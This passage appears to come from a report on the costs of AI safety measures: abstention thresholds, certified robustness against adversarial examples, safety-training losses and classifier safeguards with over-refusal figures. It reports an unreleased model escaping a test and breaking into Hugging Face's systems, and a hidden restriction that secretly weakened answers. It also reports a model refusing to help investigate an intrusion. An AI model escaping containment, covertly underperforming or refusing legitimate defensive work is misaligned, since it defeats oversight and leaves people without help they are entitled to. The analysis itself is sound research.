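A penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer gives the same 90% confidence threshold as Chow's rule with c = 0.1. When the researchers stated the scoring rule, a second answer helped all four models at every penalty they tried. With no penalty, the models used the second answer to choose the better guess, not to decide whether to decline.

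The models were still poor at judging when to answer. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. This is a serious weakness if language models are to decide for themselves which medical or legal questions to hand over.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) has since introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not declined ones. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, later added it to its overall index. This is closer to the change that Kalai and colleagues want than another specialist test would be.

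The size of the penalty for errors affects which model scores higher. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that, in that update, Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 43%. Their hallucination rates imply that Gemini got about 40% wrong and Claude about 33%. Gemini leads if the scoring deducts one point per error, but deducting three puts Claude ahead. With a one-point penalty, answering becomes worthwhile at 50% confidence, which is far too low for a question about a drug dose.

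In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 67, and answered 79% of questions correctly. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable answered about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Two Gemini 4 models gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they did not get right, and a small model, LFM3-1.7B, gave wrong answers to 8%.

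The small model's result fits OpenAI's argument that a model can need less ability to recognise when it can't answer than to answer correctly. A model with no ability in Māori can easily decline a question in the language, while one with a little has to estimate whether it has enough to answer. But a low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model is useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests it could answer well, is a separate problem.

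### When confidence is wrong

All of these methods for declining need some sign that a case is doubtful. A system most needs to decline unfamiliar cases, but its confidence is least reliable on them. Zoppi and colleagues cite a finding that a common class of neural networks is almost always highly confident about inputs far from the training data. In these networks, the scores for different labels eventually change at a constant rate as an input moves further away, so the gap between them usually widens. With two labels, a gap of 2 gives 88% confidence and a gap of 10 gives more than 99.99%, even if nothing in the training data resembles the input.

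In the worked example, suppose 50 of the 800 apparently easy cases belong to an unfamiliar type. The model's confidence on them is 98%, but it is right only half the time. It makes 25 errors on these 50 cases and 15 on the other 750, for a total loss of 60 units including referrals. Declining the 200 doubtful cases still helps, because answering every case would raise the loss to 100 units. But most of the remaining errors come from the unfamiliar cases, which nobody had reason to check.

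Conformal prediction doesn't solve this, since its guarantee requires new cases to come from the same source as the calibration cases. Alur and colleagues warn that every new patient may differ from the training data in some way. Zoppi and colleagues are more hopeful about plainly unusual inputs, because the features that make them hard to classify can also make them easy to detect. But they know of no defence with a proven record in use against images that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes.

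Developers can simulate a surprise by testing a system on something they left out of its training. Khokhar and colleagues describe training an intrusion detector on three kinds of attack and testing it on a fourth. The developers already know about the fourth kind, so the test has the same limit that the National Academies identified for unfamiliar objects on the road.

Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would have missed the asthma rule, because the rule matched a real pattern in the hospital records. A network could have made confident predictions for patients with asthma, and calibration on held-out records would have supported that confidence. Abstention protects patients only from errors that come with low confidence or unusual inputs.

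### Who takes the other cases

Chow's rule treats c as fixed, but each referral takes someone's time. If a hospital's system reads 1,000 scans a day and refers 200, and a doctor spends five minutes on each referral, the referrals take nearly 17 hours of doctors' time a day. When doctors are already busy, further referrals delay other patients, so c rises. *IyawoBench* penalises needless emergency referrals for this reason.

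The doctors also receive unusually difficult cases. In the worked example, the model would have been wrong on about 30% of them. If doctors would be wrong on about 35%, referring these patients is worse than letting the model answer, even if the doctors' time is free. A hospital therefore needs to know how accurate its doctors are on the referred cases, because their average accuracy over all patients could be much higher.

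Developers can reduce the number of referrals by making the model better at telling its likely errors from its likely successes. If the model in the example could perfectly identify its 60 errors among the 200 doubtful cases, it would refer only those 60, and the total cost would fall from 36 units to 22. Most real systems refer many cases they would have got right.

### When stopping is dangerous

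Some systems have an obvious safe way to decline. Zoppi and colleagues explain that conventional railway equipment relies on regular messages from its components and treats prolonged silence as a fault. A classifier that withholds doubtful outputs suits this arrangement because repeated omissions bring the train to a safe state.

A self-driving car can decline to classify a sign for only a limited time. Suppose it can read a stop sign from 80 metres away, needs 50 metres to stop, and is travelling at 20 metres per second. It has 1.5 seconds to reject unclear images and look again. After that it must brake or carry on, and if it still declines to decide, it carries on. If it brakes hard for a sign that isn't there, the car behind may hit it.

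An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so it must have another way to fly safely when a system gives no output. A car's braking system can't switch itself off when it detects a fault, either. Serban describes a system that instead loses performance gradually and warns the driver to reach a safe place in time.

The backup also has to be good enough for the job. Serban notes that only neural networks recognise objects well, and that different networks tend to share weaknesses, so a second network may fail on the same image as the first. A simpler program would fail differently but might not recognise the object at all. Braking is a good backup for a warehouse robot because it requires little information about the robot's surroundings.

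Serban expects engineers to choose a less powerful algorithm whose safety properties they can verify for a spacecraft in deep space, where help from Earth would arrive too late. He adds that this verification is almost impossible for complicated tasks. If no person can take over and no simple action is safe, engineers must either accept the strong model's errors or provide assurance for every case.

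## How much accuracy a proof of robustness costs

A mathematical proof is one way to provide assurance for every case. For systems that label images, researchers mostly try to prove *robustness*, meaning that no change below a stated size alters a network's label for an image. Ordinary networks lack this property. An attacker can often find a change too small for people to see that makes a network mislabel an image it had labeled correctly. Researchers call the altered image an *adversarial example*.

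*Standard accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker picks the worst permitted change to each image. *Certified accuracy* is the share it labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no permitted change alters the label. Robust accuracy is usually unknown, because a failed attack does not rule out a better one. It lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under the best attack found.

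Networks whose robustness can be proved are less accurate on ordinary images. Switching to a simple interpretable model does not avoid this loss, because such models do not work well on photographs. Better methods may remove the loss if it comes from the immaturity of current ones, but if it comes from the nature of the task, developers have to choose between accuracy and proof.

### A task that forces a choice

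Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that a robust classifier must lose accuracy on some tasks. Their example has two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the correct label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. There are also many weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average very slightly above zero for class +1 and very slightly below zero for class −1.

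With 10,000 weak features, that average might be 0.03. Each weak feature then has the correct sign only about 51% of the time. But the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. Training for standard accuracy therefore produces a classifier that relies on the weak features.

Now an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. This is tiny compared with the random variation in each weak feature, but it moves each weak feature's mean from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side. The accuracy of a classifier that uses only the weak features falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. The attack cannot reverse the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attacker.

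Combining the features does not solve the problem. Of 1,000 inputs, the strong feature agrees with the label on 950 and disagrees on 50. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes, and its robust accuracy is highest if all 10 are among those 50. Even then, it follows the weak features on the other 40, which is 80% of the inputs where the two kinds of feature conflict.

When the attacker reverses the weak features of the other 950 inputs, they look just like inputs where the features conflict, but now the strong feature is correct. The classifier gets only 20% of them right, or 190. It gets the original 50 wrong, because after the attack all their features indicate the wrong label. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%.

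In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's standard accuracy is 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

pδ / (1 − p).

The limit on robust accuracy rises to 76% at 96% standard accuracy, and to 95% at 95% standard accuracy. The strong feature alone achieves 95% on both. More training data would not raise these limits, because the conflict between standard and robust accuracy is part of the task.

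The theorem shows that such tasks exist, but not that every task is like this. If the strong feature were always right, a classifier could use it and lose no accuracy. The loss also depends on how far an attacker can move each feature. If the limit were only 0.005, the weak-feature classifier would still be about 99.4% accurate.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) give a more extreme example in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Inputs lie along a line, and the correct label alternates in stretches as long as the largest change an attacker is allowed to make. The most accurate classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can make it wrong on all of them. A classifier that gives every input the same label is wrong half the time, and no attack can raise its error rate. It therefore has higher robust accuracy than the first classifier, although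 its output gives users no information about the input.

### Whether real images are like the examples

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that real image classes are well separated. In standard image sets, pictures from different classes differ by more than twice the change that researchers usually permit. A box containing all of one picture's permitted variations would therefore not overlap the box for any picture from another class. A classifier that gave everything in each box the label of its picture would be both accurate and robust. On this view, the accuracy lost in practice comes from how people train networks.

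The argument rules out Zhang's example as a model of these image sets, because the classes in that example touch. It is a weaker objection to the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. With 10,000 weak features, two inputs from opposite classes almost always differ by several units on at least one feature, while changing each input by 0.06 can close a gap of only 0.12. A sample from their example would therefore pass the separation test, even though no classifier can be both 99% accurate and highly robust on new inputs from the same source. Separation among the pictures in a collection shows that a robust classifier exists for those pictures, but a useful classifier must also handle new ones.

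Human vision is perhaps better evidence that accuracy and robustness are compatible, since people recognise photographs despite tiny changes to the pixels. Tsipras and colleagues respond that networks outscore people on some image tests, possibly because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. Even if a perfect classifier exists, today's networks may owe part of their accuracy to these patterns and lose that part when training rules the patterns out. Consistent with this account, training against attacks sometimes raised standard accuracy in their experiments when there were few training images, especially on handwritten digits, but lowered it with the full training sets.

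Theory therefore leaves the size of the cost open, and researchers have to measure it.

### How certified training works

In the worst case, the time needed to check a network's robustness exactly grows exponentially with the network's size. Developers therefore use *certified training*, which trains a network so that its robustness is easier to prove.

The most common version uses *interval bound propagation*. The developer replaces each pixel value with the range of values it could take after a permitted change, then calculates the resulting range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, no permitted change can alter the answer.

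For example, a toy network might take two pixels, a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, and label the image a cat if its score exceeds 0.3. One unit computes a − b, another outputs b, and the score is their sum. If each pixel may move by 0.1, a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.2 and 0.4. The first unit then lies between 0 and 0.4 and the second between 0.2 and 0.4. Adding these ranges gives a calculated score between 0.2 and 0.8, so the proof fails because 0.2 is below 0.3.

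The label was in fact safe, since the score always equals a and never falls below 0.4. The calculation fails to show this because it treats b as if it could be high in one unit and low in the other at the same time. If each pixel may move by only 0.05, the lowest calculated score is 0.35 and the proof succeeds.

In a deep network, this slack builds up from layer to layer. Certified training reduces it by penalising a network for wide ranges as well as for wrong answers. The original method minimises

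κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (worst-case loss),

where the worst-case loss comes from the least favourable values in the calculated ranges. At κ = 1 this is ordinary training, and at κ = 0 only the worst case counts. Developers usually begin with tiny ranges and widen them gradually, because training is unstable otherwise.

Newer methods replace the ordinary loss with the loss on adversarial examples found during training. An attack may miss the worst change, so it can underestimate the worst-case loss, while the ranges overestimate it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two estimates. Another method, SABR, calculates ranges for a smaller box placed near the adversarial example.

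After training, a slower program tries to complete the final proofs by splitting each problem into smaller ones with tighter ranges. If it runs out of time on an image, that image does not count towards certified accuracy, even if the network is robust on it.

### What the proof adds to the cost

Some of the lost accuracy comes from making a network robust and some from making that robustness provable. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gives figures that help separate the two. It compares networks of the same design, some trained to resist attacks and others trained to be provably robust, on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and frogs. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a permitted change of 2/255 lets each value move by up to two steps.

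| Permitted change | Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Against attacks | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | For proof | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Against attacks | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | For proof | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images, because proofs about the networks trained against attacks take so long. Making the network provable lowered standard accuracy by 6.7 percentage points at the smaller change and by 23 at the larger. Networks with ordinary training often exceed 95% on CIFAR-10, though usually with bigger designs, so going from no robustness to provable robustness lowers accuracy by more than these figures.

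The networks trained for proof also did slightly worse under attack, but developers can know their robust accuracy more precisely. At 2/255, it lies between about 64% and 71% for the network trained for proof, and between about 1% and 73% for the other network. That uncertainty is a practical concern because researchers have repeatedly proposed defences that worked against known attacks and then failed against stronger ones, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

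Which network is better depends on how often attacks occur and how far one trusts the attack results. Suppose a share q of images come from an attacker who always finds the worst permitted change. Counting only what De Palma's figures guarantee, the network trained for proof is better when q is above about 10%. If the tested attacks are as strong as any that will ever be found, the other network is better at every value of q. A developer who chooses the network trained for proof therefore gives up accuracy for protection against attacks that nobody has yet discovered.

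The amount of accuracy lost to a proof of robustness is also not fixed. De Palma's method trains a network whose robustness can be proved to imitate the internal features of a network trained against attacks. Over six runs with perturbations of up to 2/255, this raised average standard accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. Since both rose, the earlier networks had been losing more accuracy than their proofs required.

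### The curve between accuracy and proof

A single pair of standard and certified accuracy figures is a poor basis for judging a training method, because changing the method's weights can raise one figure and lower the other. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, therefore mapped a curve for each method. They used an automatic search to try 300 combinations of settings for each method on each image set, then kept the networks that no other network from the same method beat on both measures.

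They used CIFAR-10, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and Tiny ImageNet, which has slightly larger photographs in 200 classes. The table lists two strong networks for each test, one favouring standard accuracy and the other certified accuracy.

| Image set | Permitted change | Favouring standard accuracy | Favouring certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 (about 77/255) | 98.8% standard, 93.4% certified | 98.5% standard, 94.0% certified |
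| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 82.0% standard, 64.1% certified | 79.9% standard, 64.5% certified |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.1% standard, 34.3% certified | 51.0% standard, 35.4% certified |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 42.1% standard, 27.4% certified | 39.8% standard, 30.7% certified |

The loss of accuracy varies greatly between tasks. Handwritten digits are mostly pure black and white, so they stay readable after large changes, and a network can be robust with little loss. The loss is much greater for photographs.

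The tradeoff between standard and certified accuracy also varies along the curves. On Tiny ImageNet, giving up 2.4 points of standard accuracy raises certified accuracy by 3.3 points. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, giving up 2.1 points raises it by only 0.4, which is within the variation between training runs, so a developer would have little reason to choose the network with lower standard accuracy there.

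Kaulen and colleagues found that careful tuning improved several methods, including old ones. At 2/255, their search raised one method's standard accuracy from the published 71.5% to 76.8% and its certified accuracy from 54.0% to 59.9%. Some of the field's apparent progress had therefore come from better settings for newer methods rather than better ideas.

Certified accuracy has nearly stopped improving at larger permitted changes. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a 2021 version of the original method reached 35.0%, and no result in the researchers' comparison exceeds 35.5%. Standard accuracy at that level has improved by a few points.

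The limit may belong to this family of methods rather than to the task. De Palma lists a result for SortNet, a network with a different structure, that reaches 40.4% certified and 54.8% standard accuracy at 8/255. SortNet belongs to a group called *Lipschitz-bounded* networks, whose structure limits how fast the output scores can change as the input changes. If the winning score leads by a margin M and no more than L units of output change can result from one unit of input change, then no change smaller than

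M / (L√2)

can alter the label, where distance means the ordinary straight-line distance between images. Developers get this guarantee from a single run of the network. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's lead of 10.2 disappears within a distance of about 0.07, while a Lipschitz-bounded network guarantees its label for the same photograph up to about 0.24.

More training data also reduces the loss of accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set for CIFAR-10 adds about five points of certified accuracy. Developers can generate extra images artificially, but the computation required grows quickly. In related work on robustness without proof, researchers trained on 300 million generated images and reached 74% robust accuracy. They predicted that closing most of the remaining gap to about 90% would take roughly a billion times as much computation.

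### Settings chosen on the test images

Most published figures for certified training are too favourable because researchers have commonly used the test images to choose their settings. They may therefore have picked settings that happen to suit those particular images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for their main results so that they could compare them with earlier ones, and De Palma's figures have the same flaw.

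Kaulen and colleagues then repeated their CIFAR-10 search, using a fifth of the training images to choose the settings and the test images only for the final score. Every curve was worse than before at 2/255, and almost every curve was worse at 8/255. They concluded that earlier evaluations had substantially overstated how well these networks perform on new images. If the networks also had fewer images to learn from, that could account for part of the drop. Either way, the accuracies in the table above are probably higher than a developer would get in practice.

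### Ten networks that differ by chance

The *seed*, which determines the random numbers that training starts from, can matter even more than tuning. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds, then tried to prove each one robust on 100 test images.

The networks had almost identical standard accuracy, averaging 99.5% with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. At a permitted change of 0.007, their certified robustness averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The same experiment on detecting frost in NASA images of Mars gave a standard deviation of up to 11.8 points. A developer therefore cannot tell a network's certified robustness from its accuracy.

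Much of the spread on MNIST is probably due to how steeply the rate of successful proofs drops as the permitted change grows. The average rate fell from 81.6% at a permitted change of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so networks whose proofs begin to fail at slightly different permitted changes can have very different scores at 0.007. Le and Cao also gave the proof program only five minutes per image, so some networks may have scored lower because they were harder to check, not because they were less robust.

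Le and Cao argue that this variation casts doubt on eleven papers that reported improvements of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals. The comparison is not quite fair, because Le and Cao's ten networks had ordinary training, while those papers used certified training, which is designed to make robustness provable. Kaulen and colleagues found that with certified training, the standard deviation between random seeds was at most 0.5 points. An improvement of several points would easily exceed that, but an improvement of half a point would not.

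Choosing the best-performing seed is not a dependable solution. When Le and Cao split their test images in half, the MNIST networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97. On the Mars images the correlation fell as low as 0.31, though each half had only 50 images, so chance may have weakened it.

The study also lets us compare ordinary and certified training. On MNIST, Kaulen's network with 94.0% certified accuracy has a standard accuracy of 98.5%, about one point below Le and Cao's networks, but its proofs cover input changes at least 40 times as large. The network designs differ, but the figures suggest that provable robustness can require little loss of accuracy when the task is easy enough.

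### Measuring the cost in real use

Tests on handwritten digits and tiny photographs can't show how much accuracy a hospital or railway would lose by requiring a proof of robustness. The image changes these proofs cover are also artificial, as Alur and colleagues pointed out. Making a whole image just over 1% brighter shifts its colour values by 3/255, which is outside a guarantee for changes of up to 2/255. Brau and colleagues note that small adversarial changes rarely occur by chance, so a guarantee against them is most useful where someone might attack the system.

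A certified label can also be wrong, because a certificate shows only that the label is stable. Testers can count only correct labels toward certified accuracy because they know the right answers, but a system in use does not have them. A network that confidently reads a red signal as green could therefore produce a valid certificate for that mistake. The software that issues certificates can also be faulty. Brau and colleagues describe a certifier that reported 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust up to a distance at which researchers could still find adversarial examples.

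Some researchers have begun to work on practical tasks. Brau and colleagues cite work on networks that outline structures in medical images, and on text classifiers whose guarantees cover a certain number of edits to the text. But we can't tell how much accuracy is lost by requiring a guarantee in a new field unless someone also measures the accuracy of the best network without one.

For railway signals, a useful study would first record how glare, dirt and rain alter camera images, then use those records to define the changes a network must withstand. The researchers would train networks of the same design in three ways: ordinary training, training against the recorded disturbances, and training for provable robustness. They would repeat each with several random seeds and choose all settings on separate images. They would then count missed red signals and false alarms on new journeys, weighting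 each error by the harm it causes. If the provably robust network missed no more red signals than the others and raised only a few more false alarms, the case for requiring proof would be strong. If it missed many more red signals in ordinary weather, requiring proof would make passengers less safe in those conditions.

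## What safety measures cost in language models

Developers can prove little about how a frontier language model will behave, so to reduce harm they instead train it to refuse dangerous requests and use separate programs to check what users ask and what the model writes. Safety training can lower a model's scores on tasks unrelated to safety, and both measures can lead to refusals of harmless requests. The checks also require more computing, and some of them pass questions to a weaker model.

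### Lower scores after safety training

Researchers call the loss of ability an *alignment tax*, a term that *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. Early evidence came from training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues made the first thorough study of the tax and found that this training weakened translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. Of the remedies they tried, merging models worked best, for instance by averaging the parameters from before and after the training, though a slight loss remained.

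The issue returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the loss for such models. Let J(θ) be a model's score on reasoning tasks when its parameters are θ, and let θ₀ be the parameters before safety training. The change is

J(θ) − J(θ₀),

and if it is negative, its size is the *safety tax*.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured this change in the reasoning model s1.1-32B. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the set five times. One version of the training data, DirectRefusal, had a short fixed thought before each refusal, while the other, SafeChain, had long reasoning. They then tested the model on two sets of mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions, and counted how many of 1,000 new harmful questions it gave a harmful answer to.

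| Stage of training | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal as well | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain as well | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal lowered the model's reasoning accuracy by 30.9 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for SafeChain. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model less accurate than it had been before reasoning training.

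Jiang and colleagues had reported that their SafeChain data made models safer and even improved some reasoning scores, but Huang and colleagues found a loss on all three tests. Some of these losses are small in absolute terms. One of the mathematics tests has only 30 problems, so a fall from 40% to 30% means three more wrong answers.

Results for two other reasoning models suggest that a given gain in safety does not come with a fixed loss in reasoning ability. After SafeChain training, a DeepSeek model lost one point on the science questions, or two questions out of 198, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A model called LIMO lost eight points and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost little because a related model had written the SafeChain data, so the training changed its usual way of writing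 less.

They describe their procedure as a simplified version of what companies do. Training a model only on refusals is crude, and the 31-point loss is better read as a warning about careless safety training than as the normal result of making a model safer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* lists gentler methods. Some developers filter safety examples written by an existing reasoning model, and others freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* aims to make the model safer with no loss of performance. It first teaches the model to reason about safety, then picks training questions of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that pass automatic checks.

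### Refusing harmless requests

Developers can leave the model as it is and add *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous content. The model's reasoning ability stays the same, so the drawbacks are wrongly blocked requests and extra computing.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced safety classifiers in 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7% on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations with Claude. That is about 19 more refused conversations, an increase Anthropic described as not statistically significant.

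Even a low rate of needless refusals can mean many mistakes for each success, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every million conversations are dangerous and a classifier stops 90 of them. If it also blocks 0.38% of the harmless ones, that is about 3,800 conversations, or 42 for every dangerous one it stops. The classifier is worth using if a dangerous answer is more than 42 times as bad as a needless refusal, which is surely true of help with a biological weapon but probably not of a rude joke.

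The next version had much smaller drawbacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it refused 0.05% of harmless requests over a month of real use and increased computing by about 1%. In the example, that refusal rate would cut the needless refusals for each dangerous conversation stopped from 42 to between five and six. The comparison is approximate because the two rates come from different traffic.

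Most of the savings in computing come from checking in two stages. A very cheap first check reuses calculations the model has already made, and only the conversations it flags go to a more expensive classifier. If the first check adds 0.5% to the computing bill, and the second would add 25% if it ran on everything but runs on only 2% of conversations, the total is

0.5% + 0.02 × 25% = 1%.

The first check can afford to be suspicious because a false alarm there costs a little computing and not a refusal.

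### Handing requests to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers that cover a much wider range of requests. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Selected security organisations got the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

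Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and it conceded that they were "still stricter than would be ideal". A simple product gives the average loss. If the safeguards reroute a share f of tasks, and the stronger model's success rate on those tasks is higher by g, overall success falls by

f × g.

With f below 5%, success over all sessions could fall by at most five percentage points, even if the weaker model failed every time.

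However, that figure is a poor measure of over-refusal because it includes requests that the safeguards were right to catch. It also counts sessions rather than affected answers. According to Anthropic's help pages, a conversation stays on the Opus model after a flagged question until the user switches back, so one flag can affect many later answers.

The loss is also uneven across users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. In Anthropic's tests, an August update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, which mostly helped people asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the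 weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Average performance barely reflects such a loss when the affected group is small. If biologists were 1% of users and their success rate fell by 20 points, the overall rate would fall by 0.2 points.

The effect of safeguards on performance could be measured directly in September 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again a single model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of technical work on a computer. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The blog post adds that the 66 tasks cover fields such as physics simulation,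 formal proofs and graphics-chip performance, and that none concerns cybersecurity. If so, the safeguards lowered the score without preventing any misuse.

Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could account for part of the 5.1-point gap. The previous version, Fable 5, had scored 42.0%, so users gained far more from the new model than they lost to its safeguards.

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that users could not see. Under Anthropic's plan, quoted by Willison (2026), the model would still answer requests about developing frontier language models, but safeguards would make it less effective by changing the prompt or the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company made the restriction visible within days and, Willison reports, apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". The restriction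 had a negligible effect on average performance, but a researcher who got a bad answer could not tell whether the model was incapable or held back.

### Defenders in a hurry

Safety measures can hinder security teams because much of their work resembles an attack. Bianco (2026) makes this argument in *The safety penalty*, published on the blog of Cisco Talos, a security company's research group. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud-based model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to one it could run itself, which delayed the response. Bianco argues that most organisations lack the expertise to make that switch during an attack.

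Cisco sells security products, and Bianco describes one incident at second hand, without saying how long the delay lasted or how often such refusals occur. Anthropic's figures are firmer evidence that safeguards were blocking legitimate work, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its product's faults. In September it said that its new cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives, and that users of its programming tool, Claude Code, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session. These percentages don't measure how many defenders lost time, or how much.

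Part of the improvement came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to search software for weaknesses, which Fable 5's safeguards had prevented. Requests for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, still go to an Opus model. If that model's answer is slightly weaker, it may be a nuisance to a defender during a routine review but a serious problem while an intruder is inside the network.

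### Advice that helps both sides

Better classifiers can shrink these losses. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem on whether classifiers could ever eliminate them. In its model, an AI advises a defender and an attacker who are playing a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both players know what is at stake, but they can't always calculate their best strategies. The AI can, but it has no information about who is asking, so it gives both sides the same advice.

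In a simple example, a guard can protect either a bank or a shop, and a thief attacks one of them. If the building is unprotected, the loss is 3 units for the bank and 1 for the shop; if it is protected, the theft fails. If the guard protects the bank with probability p, the expected loss is 3(1 − p) when the thief chooses the bank and p when he chooses the shop. These are equal at p = 3/4, which limits the expected loss to 0.75 whichever building the thief chooses.

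Suppose the AI publishes that strategy. Against a capable guard, the thief does best to attack the bank with a probability q that makes the loss the same wherever the guard stands. The loss is 1 − q if the guard is at the bank and 3q if he is at the shop, so q = 1/4.

The thief needs no help when there are only two buildings, but when each side has thousands of options, the hard part is finding out which ones are worth using. The attacker can see from the defender's published strategy which defences she uses, and can calculate which attacks do the most damage against them. He then only has to solve a set of linear equations, as in the example.

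Mattsson and colleagues conclude that no AI can meet all of these conditions:

1. Its advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
2. In at least one game, the attacker still cannot work out his.
3. Both sides receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

The proof assumes that the attacker can calculate anything the defender can and can solve linear equations. It excludes games with certain exact ties, which are very rare. The theorem matters only if the attacker could not have found his best strategy alone, which depends on an unproven conjecture about which calculations are hard. In practice, ordinary computers solve many games of this kind. Mattsson and colleagues therefore prove a similar result for a security game in which a defender divides resources between two targets, where the calculation is probably much harder.

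The theorem rules out perfect help for the defender without perfect help for the attacker. It doesn't establish how much harm would come with advice that is 90% as good, and in some games the AI can do well by choosing what to reveal. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome depends only on the defender's choice half the time and only on the attacker's choice the other half. Neither knows the right choice without advice, so each wins half the time. If the AI tells everyone everything, the defender still wins only half the time. If it reveals information only when the defender's choice matters, she wins three quarters of the time. Developers would like their safeguards to separate information this way, but real questions seldom divide clearly into those that help defenders and those that help attackers.

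Deciding case by case can also backfire. In another example, an attacker who doesn't know whether a defender is strong or weak risks only a minor attack, which leaves the defender with 2 units. If an AI tries to help by vouching for strong defenders, the attacker leaves them alone and they get 3 units. But the attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack on everyone else, leaving them with −10. The average falls from 2 to −3.5. Defenders would do better on average if the AI committed to silence, which is an argument for refusing some kinds of question outright even when a particular answer looks helpful.

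Anthropic's pair of models shows the two main ways of working within the theorem's limits. Fable sends sensitive questions to a weaker model, which makes it somewhat less helpful. Mythos drops the condition that everyone gets the same advice, because Anthropic vets the organisations that use it. Vetting spares approved users much of the loss but excludes everyone else, and in September 2026 only a set of American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described expanded programmes for security and biomedical work.

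### Competition and withheld models

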